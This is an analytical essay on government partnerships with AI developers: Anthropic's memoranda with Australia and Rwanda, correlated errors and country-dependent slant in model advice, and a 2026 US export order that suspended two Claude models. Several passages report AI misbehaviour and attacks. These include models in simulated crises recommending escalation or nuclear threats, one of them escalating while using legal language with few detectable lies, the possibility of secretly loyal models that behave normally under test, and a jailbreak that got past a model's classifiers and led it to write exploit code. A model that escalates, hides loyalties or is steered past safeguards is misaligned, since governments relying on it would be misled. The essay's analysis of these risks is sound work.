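A safety institute needs information that only the developer has. It can question a released model like any other customer, but the answers won't reveal how the company trained the model, what internal tests found or what is coming next. Even developers don't know everything about a new model at first, as Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said at the Singapore signing: "When we train a new model, nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are." Australia had no specific AI legislation when it signed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic signs deal with federal government*, so a voluntary exchange was probably the institute's best source of this information.

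Defenders can also point out that the memorandum does not require Australia to buy anything from Anthropic. In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, the ministers responsible, Ayres and Charlton (2026), presented the memorandum as a way to attract investment on Australia's terms. Their officials were open to agreements with other AI companies.

The argument about information is convincing, but the argument about purchases is weaker because cheap access carries the same risk of dependence as OpenAI's offers to American agencies. The US health department had Claude under an agreement that cost $1 and expired on 31 October. *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the department planned to keep Claude running for its staff through a contract awarded without competition. A competition would have helped to show whether Claude was the best product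 or just too disruptive to replace. Days after Bruce's report, Anthropic announced a 40 per cent discount for government customers, listed on its *Partnerships* page, so the price had risen from $1 to 60 per cent of the normal rate.

Australia could keep most of the benefit with less of the risk by handling safety cooperation and public service work separately. The AI Safety Institute would have its own agreement with Anthropic on findings and tests, and any work for the public service would start with an open tender. A single overarching agreement makes this separation harder.

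### The PwC Australia affair

A firm has already misused its position as an adviser to the Australian government. In the mid-2010s the Treasury was designing a law to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax by booking their Australian sales abroad. It consulted Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC Australia, part of one of the world's four largest accounting firms. Collins signed confidentiality agreements and then passed what he learned to colleagues. They used it to sell American technology companies ways around the law, which took effect in January 2016. According to an internal email, the fees from the first stage of this work were about A$2.5 million.

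The tax office became suspicious in 2016, when companies reorganised surprisingly quickly to escape the new law. It demanded documents from PwC, which claimed legal privilege over many of them. The police looked at the matter but didn't pursue it at first. In 2020 the tax office took the case to the Tax Practitioners Board, which registers tax advisers, and the board later struck Collins off for two years. The public learned of this only in January 2023, mainly through the *Australian Financial Review*. That May a Senate committee published 144 pages of PwC's emails, which showed that the information had been shared well beyond Collins.

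PwC's chief executive, Tom Seymour, soon resigned, the police opened an investigation and the firm removed several partners. PwC sold its government consulting practice to the investment firm Allegro Funds for A$1, and the practice became a separate company, Scyne Advisory. The Senate committee titled its first report *PwC: A calculated breach of trust*.

There is no evidence that Anthropic has misused anything Australia told it. An important difference between the cases is that the Treasury trusted Collins as an expert adviser, whereas officials know that Anthropic has its own interests. But Anthropic could profit from confidential information without passing it to clients. A company looking for data-centre sites could use early knowledge of the government's guidelines in its planning. Anthropic could also use what it learns in Canberra in talks with other governments. Michael Sellitto,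 who dealt with Australian officials over the memorandum, also spoke for Anthropic when Singapore signed.

### Safeguards that consultants face

Governments have developed several protections against consultants' conflicts of interest. A consultant may have to declare conflicts before starting work and again when new ones arise. An information barrier separates the staff who advise a government from colleagues who could sell what they learn, for example by giving each team separate files. American procurement rules have long limited when a contractor that writes the specifications for a system can also supply it. American agencies can also debar a firm for serious misconduct, excluding it from government contracts, usually for up to three years. PwC stayed out of new federal work in Australia for about two years under an agreement with the Department of Finance.

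The Australian memorandum contains none of these protections. Its promise of no preferential treatment applies only to the government. If Anthropic bids for a contract, it will have to follow the ordinary procurement rules, including a code of conduct for suppliers that Australia introduced after the PwC affair. The gap is in the period before a tender is issued, when the company is giving advice. The confidentiality deed might cover part of that period, but PwC's partner had also signed confidentiality agreements, and they failed because nobody was checking what the firm did with the information.

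Conflict declarations and information barriers would be easy to add. Anthropic could tell the department which contracts it is pursuing, and keep its sales staff away from unpublished policy drafts. Barring Anthropic from government contracts would be a weaker threat than barring PwC was. A government that excludes one accounting firm can hire another of similar size, but very few companies make frontier models, and the AI Safety Institute might also lose its access to information if Anthropic were excluded. Collins's first penalty was the loss of his professional licence, but an AI company's policy staff have no equivalent licence to lose.

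### Rwanda's weaker hand

Rwanda's memorandum runs for three years and offers more tangible help. According to Anthropic, developers across the government get Claude and Claude Code, with training and credits. The company will also support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce deaths from malaria and childbirth. The memorandum covers an earlier education agreement too, which included 2,000 Claude licences for teachers and a learning assistant for eight African countries. The announcement doesn't mention safety evaluations or sharing findings about the models' risks. Kenya's later joint declaration with Anthropic, from September, does include cooperation on safety, Nyambura reports in *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*.

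Bargaining power depends on what each side would lose if the talks failed. Anthropic was interested in Australia's potential for cheap renewable energy and in its copyright law, so it had reasons to stay on good terms with the government. If the talks with Rwanda had failed, Anthropic would have lost its first government partnership in Africa covering several sectors. That partnership was good publicity, but Rwanda is a small market. Rwanda would have lost tools and training that it would struggle to pay for.

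Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 patients, a quarter of the recommended number, according to Associated Press' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026). A tool that saved each worker an hour a day would matter far more there than in Australia, and patients would get less care while the government waited for perfect contract terms. The same report describes a separate project by OpenAI and the Gates Foundation that will test AI in more than 50 Rwandan clinics, so the government has a second supplier to compare with Anthropic. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan AI company Digital Umuganda, warned in the report that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda, the language of about three-quarters of the population, would be "a serious barrier to effective care".

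*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues that colonial powers and later foreign technology companies have repeatedly undermined African sovereignty, and that American and Chinese firms now control much of the continent's access to AI. It calls the result "something of a digital land grab". The paper predates Rwanda's memorandum, and its examples are mostly cloud services and data centres, such as Huawei's plan to invest $430 million. Its evidence on oversight is more directly relevant. Only 26.8 per cent of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and no African country had a dedicated safety institute. Even if Anthropic offered Rwanda the technical findings it has promised Australia, Rwanda might have nobody whose job was to examine them.

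In *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government*, Sofi (2026) argues that the memorandum is not binding, but that the dependence it creates will be real. He asks who could hold Anthropic to account if it retired a model or raised its prices, and notes that no outside body had to review the deal. His title claims more than the evidence supports, since he was writing only a month after the signing and the announcement mainly describes training and support. He also compares the deal to Huawei, which built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G network, though software that calls Claude is easier to replace than thousands of radio masts. But he is fair to Rwanda, which he sees as making a "calculated bet" that early partnerships will attract more investment.

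Sofi wants the African Union to set standard terms for these partnerships, covering disclosure, price continuity and the retirement of models. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI safety institute and tests in at least 25 African languages. Both ideas would give small countries some of the bargaining power they lack on their own. When Rwanda's memorandum expires in February 2029, ministries that built services with free credits will have to pay Anthropic's price, find another sponsor or switch models. Anthropic could refuse Rwanda's terms without losing much, but refusing terms shared by the Union's 55 members could shut it out of public services across the continent.

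## Experiments on what happens when many advisers share one model

Officials in Australia and Rwanda can use the same Claude models for advice, and officials in Abu Dhabi, Britain and the United States have used OpenAI's models. The concern is that governments sharing a model will be wrong on the same questions, even if each is wrong no more often than it was with its own advisers.

### Ten governments and one adviser

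Suppose ten governments each get advice that is wrong on 10 per cent of questions. On average, one of the ten is wrong per question, whether or not they share an adviser. If they have separate advisers who make independent errors, all ten are wrong on one question in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). If they all rely on one identical answer, all ten are wrong on one question in ten. Sharing an answer also raises the proportion of questions on which all ten are right, from 35 per cent to 90 per cent.

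The variance of the number of governments that are wrong measures how far that number strays from its average. For n governments with error rate p, and a correlation ρ between the errors of any two of them, the variance is

n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ten governments and an error rate of 0.1, this gives 0.9 when ρ is 0, 4.95 when ρ is 0.5 and 9 when ρ is 1. How often all ten fail depends on both the correlation and how they come to share errors. For example, if the governments get a common answer on half of all questions and independent answers on the rest, the correlation is 0.5 and all ten are wrong on about one question in twenty.

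Simultaneous errors can do more harm than scattered ones when the decisions affect each other. If one country bans wheat exports because of a mistaken harvest forecast, importers can buy elsewhere, but they may go short if ten countries do it at once. But if ten tax agencies each misread a clause in their own law, the damage is the sum of ten mistakes, and it hardly matters whether they happen in the same week.

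### How alike are different models?

Even if governments used different models, those models would share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford testing project, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face. When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

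Models from the same company agreed more than others. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for governments, because the models they most want to buy are also the most likely to share mistakes. However, the models in the study, which include Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, are now old.

The ρ in the formula concerns whether two advisers are wrong on the same questions, even if their wrong answers differ, so the 60 per cent figure does not measure it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) has evidence closer to ρ. Its 37 models all failed on 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in a test called MMLU-Pro. If their errors were independent, there would almost certainly be no such question, even if every model were wrong half the time. But part of the overlap would remain even if the models had nothing in common, because some questions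 are hard for everyone, including human experts, and a mistake in the answer key counts against every model.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) tested models on questions closer to those a ministry might ask. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Shared errors probably explain much of the vote's shortfall, because 15 independent models that were each right 80 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority on more than 99 per cent of questions. They may not explain all of it, since weak models can lower a vote's accuracy even when errors are independent. The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better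 models or from "grounding", which here means making the model work from the text of the law.

Officials also ask for ideas, and those requests have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how close the lists were. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical lists. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

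Those scores overstate how similar the answers are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from the original study and found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas. Two replies to the same request share a topic and a style, which is enough to make them look similar. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be. When asked for a metaphor about time, newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compared it to a river in 80.5 per cent of their answers, but people have also made that comparison since the time of Heraclitus.

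Schaeffer and colleagues also tried asking for something unusual. This reduced the share of the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas. A ministry that wants options its neighbours haven't seen could make the same request, though it may not help much.

### Sensible choices with a worse result

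Governments might not avoid shared errors on their own, even if those errors are dangerous. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows why, using a mathematical model in which two firms, in random order, hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own judgement or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is a level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better using it whatever its rival does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both relied on their own judgement.

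A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two governments each want to hire a chief scientist, and one applicant is outstanding. Each government's own panel picks her 50 per cent of the time if she is still available. The shared algorithm ranks her first 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise ranks her too low for either government to reach.

- If both use their panels, one of them hires her 75 per cent of the time, so each gets her 37.5 per cent of the time.
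- If both use the algorithm, one of them hires her 70 per cent of the time, so each gets her 35 per cent of the time.
- If only one uses the algorithm, that government gets her 52.5 per cent of the time and the other 32.5 per cent.

Each government does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if they had kept their panels. Two panels do better as a pair because when one overlooks a candidate, the other assesses her independently.

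The loss in this example is small, and a later theoretical paper suggests that it usually would be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk. Both papers study employers competing for candidates whom only one of them can hire. Governments compete this way when they recruit scientists or choose embassy sites, but not when each decides how to tax its own citizens.

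### Which country is asking?

An adviser that makes few factual errors can still lean in a direction its clients did not choose. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) looked for such leanings in foreign policy advice in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. The team came from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about an "Actor A" and an "Actor B", and the team inserted the names of real countries. In one scenario, a state that wants the resources in a border area must choose between accepting an old treaty and sending in troops.

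The seven models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The team ran the commercial ones in December 2024. When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The results were mostly the same when the team used only the scenarios common to all five countries.

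If Britain and Russia had both consulted one of those three models during a dispute, the model would have been more likely to advise Britain than Russia to use force. This could have happened without the companies intending it. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the training data may have taught the models to expect different behaviour from different kinds of government, but they did not test that explanation.

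*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, tested newer models. It put 151 nuclear scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models' choices still varied with the country they advised. Seven of the eight chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often when they advised North Korea. This pattern may be realistic, but the test can't show whether it is good advice. The scenarios differ from the earlier ones, so the result doesn't confirm the older finding about Britain and the United States.

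The newer study also found that good models do not always give similar answers. Across the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on how far to escalate, but none did on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. A ministry that changed supplier could therefore get noticeably different advice in a crisis but nearly the same advice on whether to seek nuclear weapons.

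One model does not always give the same answer. The team asked each question five times, with the options in a new order, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent, which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Ten governments that share a model would therefore sometimes get different answers, so the ρ of 1 in the worked example is an upper limit. But a model that leans towards force in most of its answers will still push most of its users towards force.

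Models can also lean for or against a proposal because of the country behind it. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two dull technical policies from 0 to 100: a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the name of the state or bloc supporting the policy changed. The table gives the average scores when the models replied with just a number.

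| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |

DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, looked neutral until Chupilkin also asked for a short justification. Its scores then fell to 61.5 for Chinese-backed policies and 47.8 for Russian-backed ones, compared with 74.8 for American-backed ones. The sample was small, with ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter. Chupilkin accepts that a supporter's identity can be a fair reason for caution, for instance when a foreign state would hold sensitive data. He objects to models applying that judgement without being asked and without disclosing how much it affected the scores. A trade ministry that wants to weigh a Chinese proposal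 on its merits could remove the sponsor's name before consulting the model, and consider the sponsor separately.

The way a dispute is described also affects how much models escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a conflict over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. In one run, Mistral Large 3 played the United States and reached the highest escalation score. Its output contained few detectable lies and justified its moves in legal and institutional language, so an official who checked that advice only for false statements would have found little wrong with it.

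All of these studies tested models in a laboratory, and none observed a government changing a decision because of what a model recommended. A test in which a model picks one of five options leaves out the intelligence reports, allies and parliament that a government has to consider, and officials can ignore a model's advice.

### Would officials be persuaded?

The effect of a model's leaning depends partly on how persuasive the model is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first version June 2026) reports four experiments on this with 6,923 people. Some of the authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also funded the research. Most participants rated a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation in which either an AI model or a person tried to persuade them. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o,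 GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the study, the AI competed against experts, including 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who had prepared for hours and could earn bonuses. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than they did. Its advantage seems to come from how much it wrote, about 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

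Participants were poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the persuader's information was inaccurate. But the AI's persuasive effect mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

The participants were recruited for an online survey, so the study doesn't show that AI can persuade officials. A minister's adviser usually knows the subject, has colleagues who disagree and can take a day to check a claim. The researchers also told the models to persuade, and a ministry's AI assistant normally has no such instruction. But an official may consult the same model every day for years, and the study can't show whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence by deciding which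 positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

### Accidental slant and hidden loyalty

A slant can arise unintentionally, but a model has a hidden loyalty when someone deliberately makes it serve a particular person, company or state and conceals this from its users. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) distinguishes such secret loyalties from open ones, in which an institution's leaders have an AI workforce that obeys only them. The paper is mainly about small groups seizing power in a country, using AI systems more capable than today's. A government that relies on a foreign model has a related worry, that the model could be secretly loyal to its developer or to the developer's home state.

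The experiments above offer evidence of slant, but they don't show that any company has built a hidden loyalty into a model. Chupilkin's results fit badly with a simple version of that suspicion, since DeepSeek, the Chinese model, marked down Chinese-backed policies once it had to give reasons. They also show that a reassuring test result is limited evidence, because DeepSeek's slant appeared under one way of asking and not under another. As far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to hide that slant. A deliberate loyalty could be much harder to find, because whoever created it would want the model to behave normally during tests.

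For the same reason, repeating ordinary benchmarks is a weak defence. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties, and want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A client government could also ask the company for evidence of who can change the model during training and how it controls those changes. This would require the company's cooperation, which few small states could insist on.

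### One model on both sides of a negotiation

Shared advice is most delicate when the governments that share it are bargaining with each other. The closest experiment, in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), put models in command of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. They could choose from 30 moves, ranging from a major withdrawal to strategic nuclear war. According to the summary by Jensen and colleagues, threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield, and models under pressure reduced their violence but never made concessions. However, commanding a state in a crisis is very different from advising diplomats.

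In a hypothetical case, an upstream country controls a dam, and a downstream country needs water in dry years. The upstream country would guarantee the water for anything above $40 million a year, and the downstream country would pay up to $70 million. Each keeps its limit secret and asks the same hosted model for help.

The model's weights do not change during a conversation, so when the downstream country types in its limit of $70 million, the upstream country can't retrieve it just by asking the same model. The figure could leak through the provider's systems or staff, but that risk has to be handled through contracts and security.

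The two sides could still learn a good deal about each other without any leak. The upstream negotiators can describe the dispute from public facts, tell the model to advise the downstream country, and ask what opening offer it would suggest. Suppose the answer is $45 million, rising to $60 million if talks stall. If the downstream team is following the model's advice, its opponents now have a fair forecast of its strategy. The downstream team can do the same to them. It can protect itself by giving the model facts that the other side doesn't have, or by using the model to analyse options and then choosing its offers without it.

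A shared error about the facts would be harder to notice. Suppose the model relies on old rainfall records and gives both teams a minimum dry-year flow of 10 cubic kilometres for the river, when the true figure is now 7. They sign a treaty that guarantees 8 to the downstream country, and the first drought makes it impossible to keep. With separate hydrologists, the two sides might well have argued over the estimate, and that would have exposed the old data. When both teams get the same number from the model, each takes the other's agreement as confirmation. At least one side should therefore have its own experts check the figures the treaty depends on.

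A common adviser can also help the two countries reach a deal. Any payment between $40 million and $70 million would leave both better off than no deal, but talks can still fail because neither side will move first. If the model suggests $55 million to both, they have an obvious figure to settle on. The benefit is greatest when both sides know about the arrangement and have agreed to it, much as they would appoint a mediator. They could give the model one shared file of facts and let it draft a single text, without telling it their private limits.

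The arrangement is less attractive when one side has a stronger version of the model, or when the provider's home state is a party to the talks. A government that used an American model to negotiate a trade agreement with the United States would be taking advice from a company that must obey US law. If GPT-5's scores in Chupilkin's test carry over to such advice, it could also favour an American proposal slightly more than the same proposal from China.

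## Claude Mythos and Fable: who had access and who lost it

A government that uses an American model for advice can suddenly lose access to it. On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer because the US government had ordered it to stop providing them to foreigners. Older Claude models kept working, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The argument over who could use Anthropic's strongest models had begun two months before the shutdown, when the decision was still largely the company's own.

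### Anthropic picks the first users

On 7 April Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Members use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers can exploit them. Attackers could also use the model to find flaws, so Anthropic didn't put it on general sale.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, but EU bodies did not get access. The EU has binding rules for general-purpose models and, on paper, more power over Anthropic than Britain does. But Britain had a team of specialists whose tests were useful to the company, and that seems to have counted for more in April.

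The EU still gets some protection from Glasswing despite being excluded. If a member finds a flaw in a widely used web browser and the browser's maker repairs it, a ministry in Madrid gets the repair too. But members are unlikely to examine the software that the ministry wrote for its own pension system. An excluded government also has to rely on what Anthropic and the British testers choose to tell it about how dangerous the model is.

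When Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations to the first 50 or so, the White House raised the objection described earlier, and from then on the company no longer decided alone who got access. It still reached an agreement covering ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in early June, about two months after the first organisations got the model.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the main model from answering when a request appears to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

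Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the main passage. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but didn't explain why these two models needed to be restricted.

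Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something, and the requirement applies at once, without a published rule or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, usually to stop sales to specific buyers. It calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because the restriction covered every foreigner.

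### Why a rule about foreigners switched off everyone

Lutnick's letter left Anthropic free to serve Americans in the United States, but to do so the company would have had to know each user's location and legal status. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their legal status. Status mattered because American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rules count everyone except citizens and lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, along with companies incorporated abroad and foreign governments.

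Many users never deal with Anthropic directly. Suppose an American insurer builds Fable 5 into its claims software, and one of the clerks using it is an Indian citizen on a work visa. Anthropic receives a request that carries the insurer's access key but doesn't show who typed it. Only the insurer could sort its staff by nationality, and it might also have to check its contractors and the people for whom automated programs send requests. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses about these indirect routes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold Fable 5 through their cloud services, which put another company between Anthropic and the user.

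The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening. With several weeks' notice, it could perhaps have asked business customers to certify their users, but it had only a few hours' notice and faced the threat of prosecution, so a complete shutdown was the safe choice.

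Lutnick and Anthropic share responsibility for the shutdown. Lutnick's rule cut off only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off Americans too because it couldn't tell them apart. The administration may not have minded. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had already asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and that the company had resisted. A nationality rule that no company could apply in one evening had the same effect as the recall Anthropic had resisted. It isn't known whether Lutnick intended this.

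### What the government feared

The fullest account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents it alongside Anthropic's account. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The partner was Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies its computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused and put its product ahead of safety.

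Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same night, called the jailbreak narrow. It said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every such finding led to a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

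After two weeks of review, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable had gone beyond fixing flaws and written code showing how to exploit one. But every other model Anthropic tested produced the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If those results are right, blocking Fable took nothing away from attackers, who could have used Kimi instead. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake, so an independent repeat would be useful.

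The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Only a few vetted partners had that model, with fewer safeguards because Anthropic trusted them, so a trick for getting past Fable's classifiers gave them nothing new. Other reports suggest that officials were also worried about who those partners were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that American officials thought some were too close to China, and that they reportedly meant a South Korean telecoms company. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* attributes the restrictions to a concern that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. A partner with Chinese business ties is much less alarming than a China-linked group using the model, and neither report establishes which of the two officials had evidence for.

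Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. He told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and was not "based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are compatible, since a government may decide that even strong safeguards aren't enough for a model this capable. But outsiders can't tell whether that was the reasoning, because the evaluation hasn't been published.

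### The demand for a statutory process

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block a dangerous model. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for that power. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei wanted a third party to assess the model first and wanted safeguards against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. On 12 June Anthropic again asked for such safeguards, calling for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

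Some observers thought the company had invited the order by describing its models as so dangerous. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." This criticism would discourage companies from publishing warnings that governments need about their products.

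A statutory process would also need a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores four things: how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. A common scale would be better than a private letter. But the companies drafting it will be judged by it, and Amazon is also Anthropic's investor, its supplier and the source of the original complaint. A government that adopted the scale would do well to have someone other than these companies set the thresholds.

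### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

American export law controls goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to make or use something. A foreign user of Fable 5 receives only text, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The department therefore had to treat the use of a model as a kind of export.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls both steps in that reasoning new: treating the model itself as a controlled item, and treating remote access as its release. The department had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power. The regulation that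 Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for cutting off Canada.

The department's best reply is probably that a model can be distilled, meaning someone can send it a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. If the answers reveal enough to reproduce the model, giving access starts to resemble handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that a skilled engineer can also work backwards from an ordinary finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules don't treat showing the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks dangerous answers, such as instructions for an attack, might themselves be controlled technology, but that a ban on all foreign use would be justified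 only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop them.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, as The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown describe. It dropped the case once access returned, and its lawyer Diana Shutzer complained that any company building on American AI still faced the same threat, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on the order, and the government kept the power to issue another.

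### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its main terms, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. The letter avoided the nationality problem by approving organisations instead of people. The insurer's Indian clerk could use the model if the insurer was on the list.

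Accounts differ on whether part of the service returned on 26 June or 30 June. A letter of 26 June gave Anthropic permission to restore access for approved organisations. After receiving it, Anthropic told Axios that it was still "working to provision" them. On 30 June it wrote that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, so they regained access sometime between the letter and that statement.

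Also on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the June controls on both models in a post on X, which Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

| Who | 9–12 June | After 12 June | After the 26 June letter | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General users, in any country | Fable 5 | Older Claude models only | Older Claude models only | Fable 5 |
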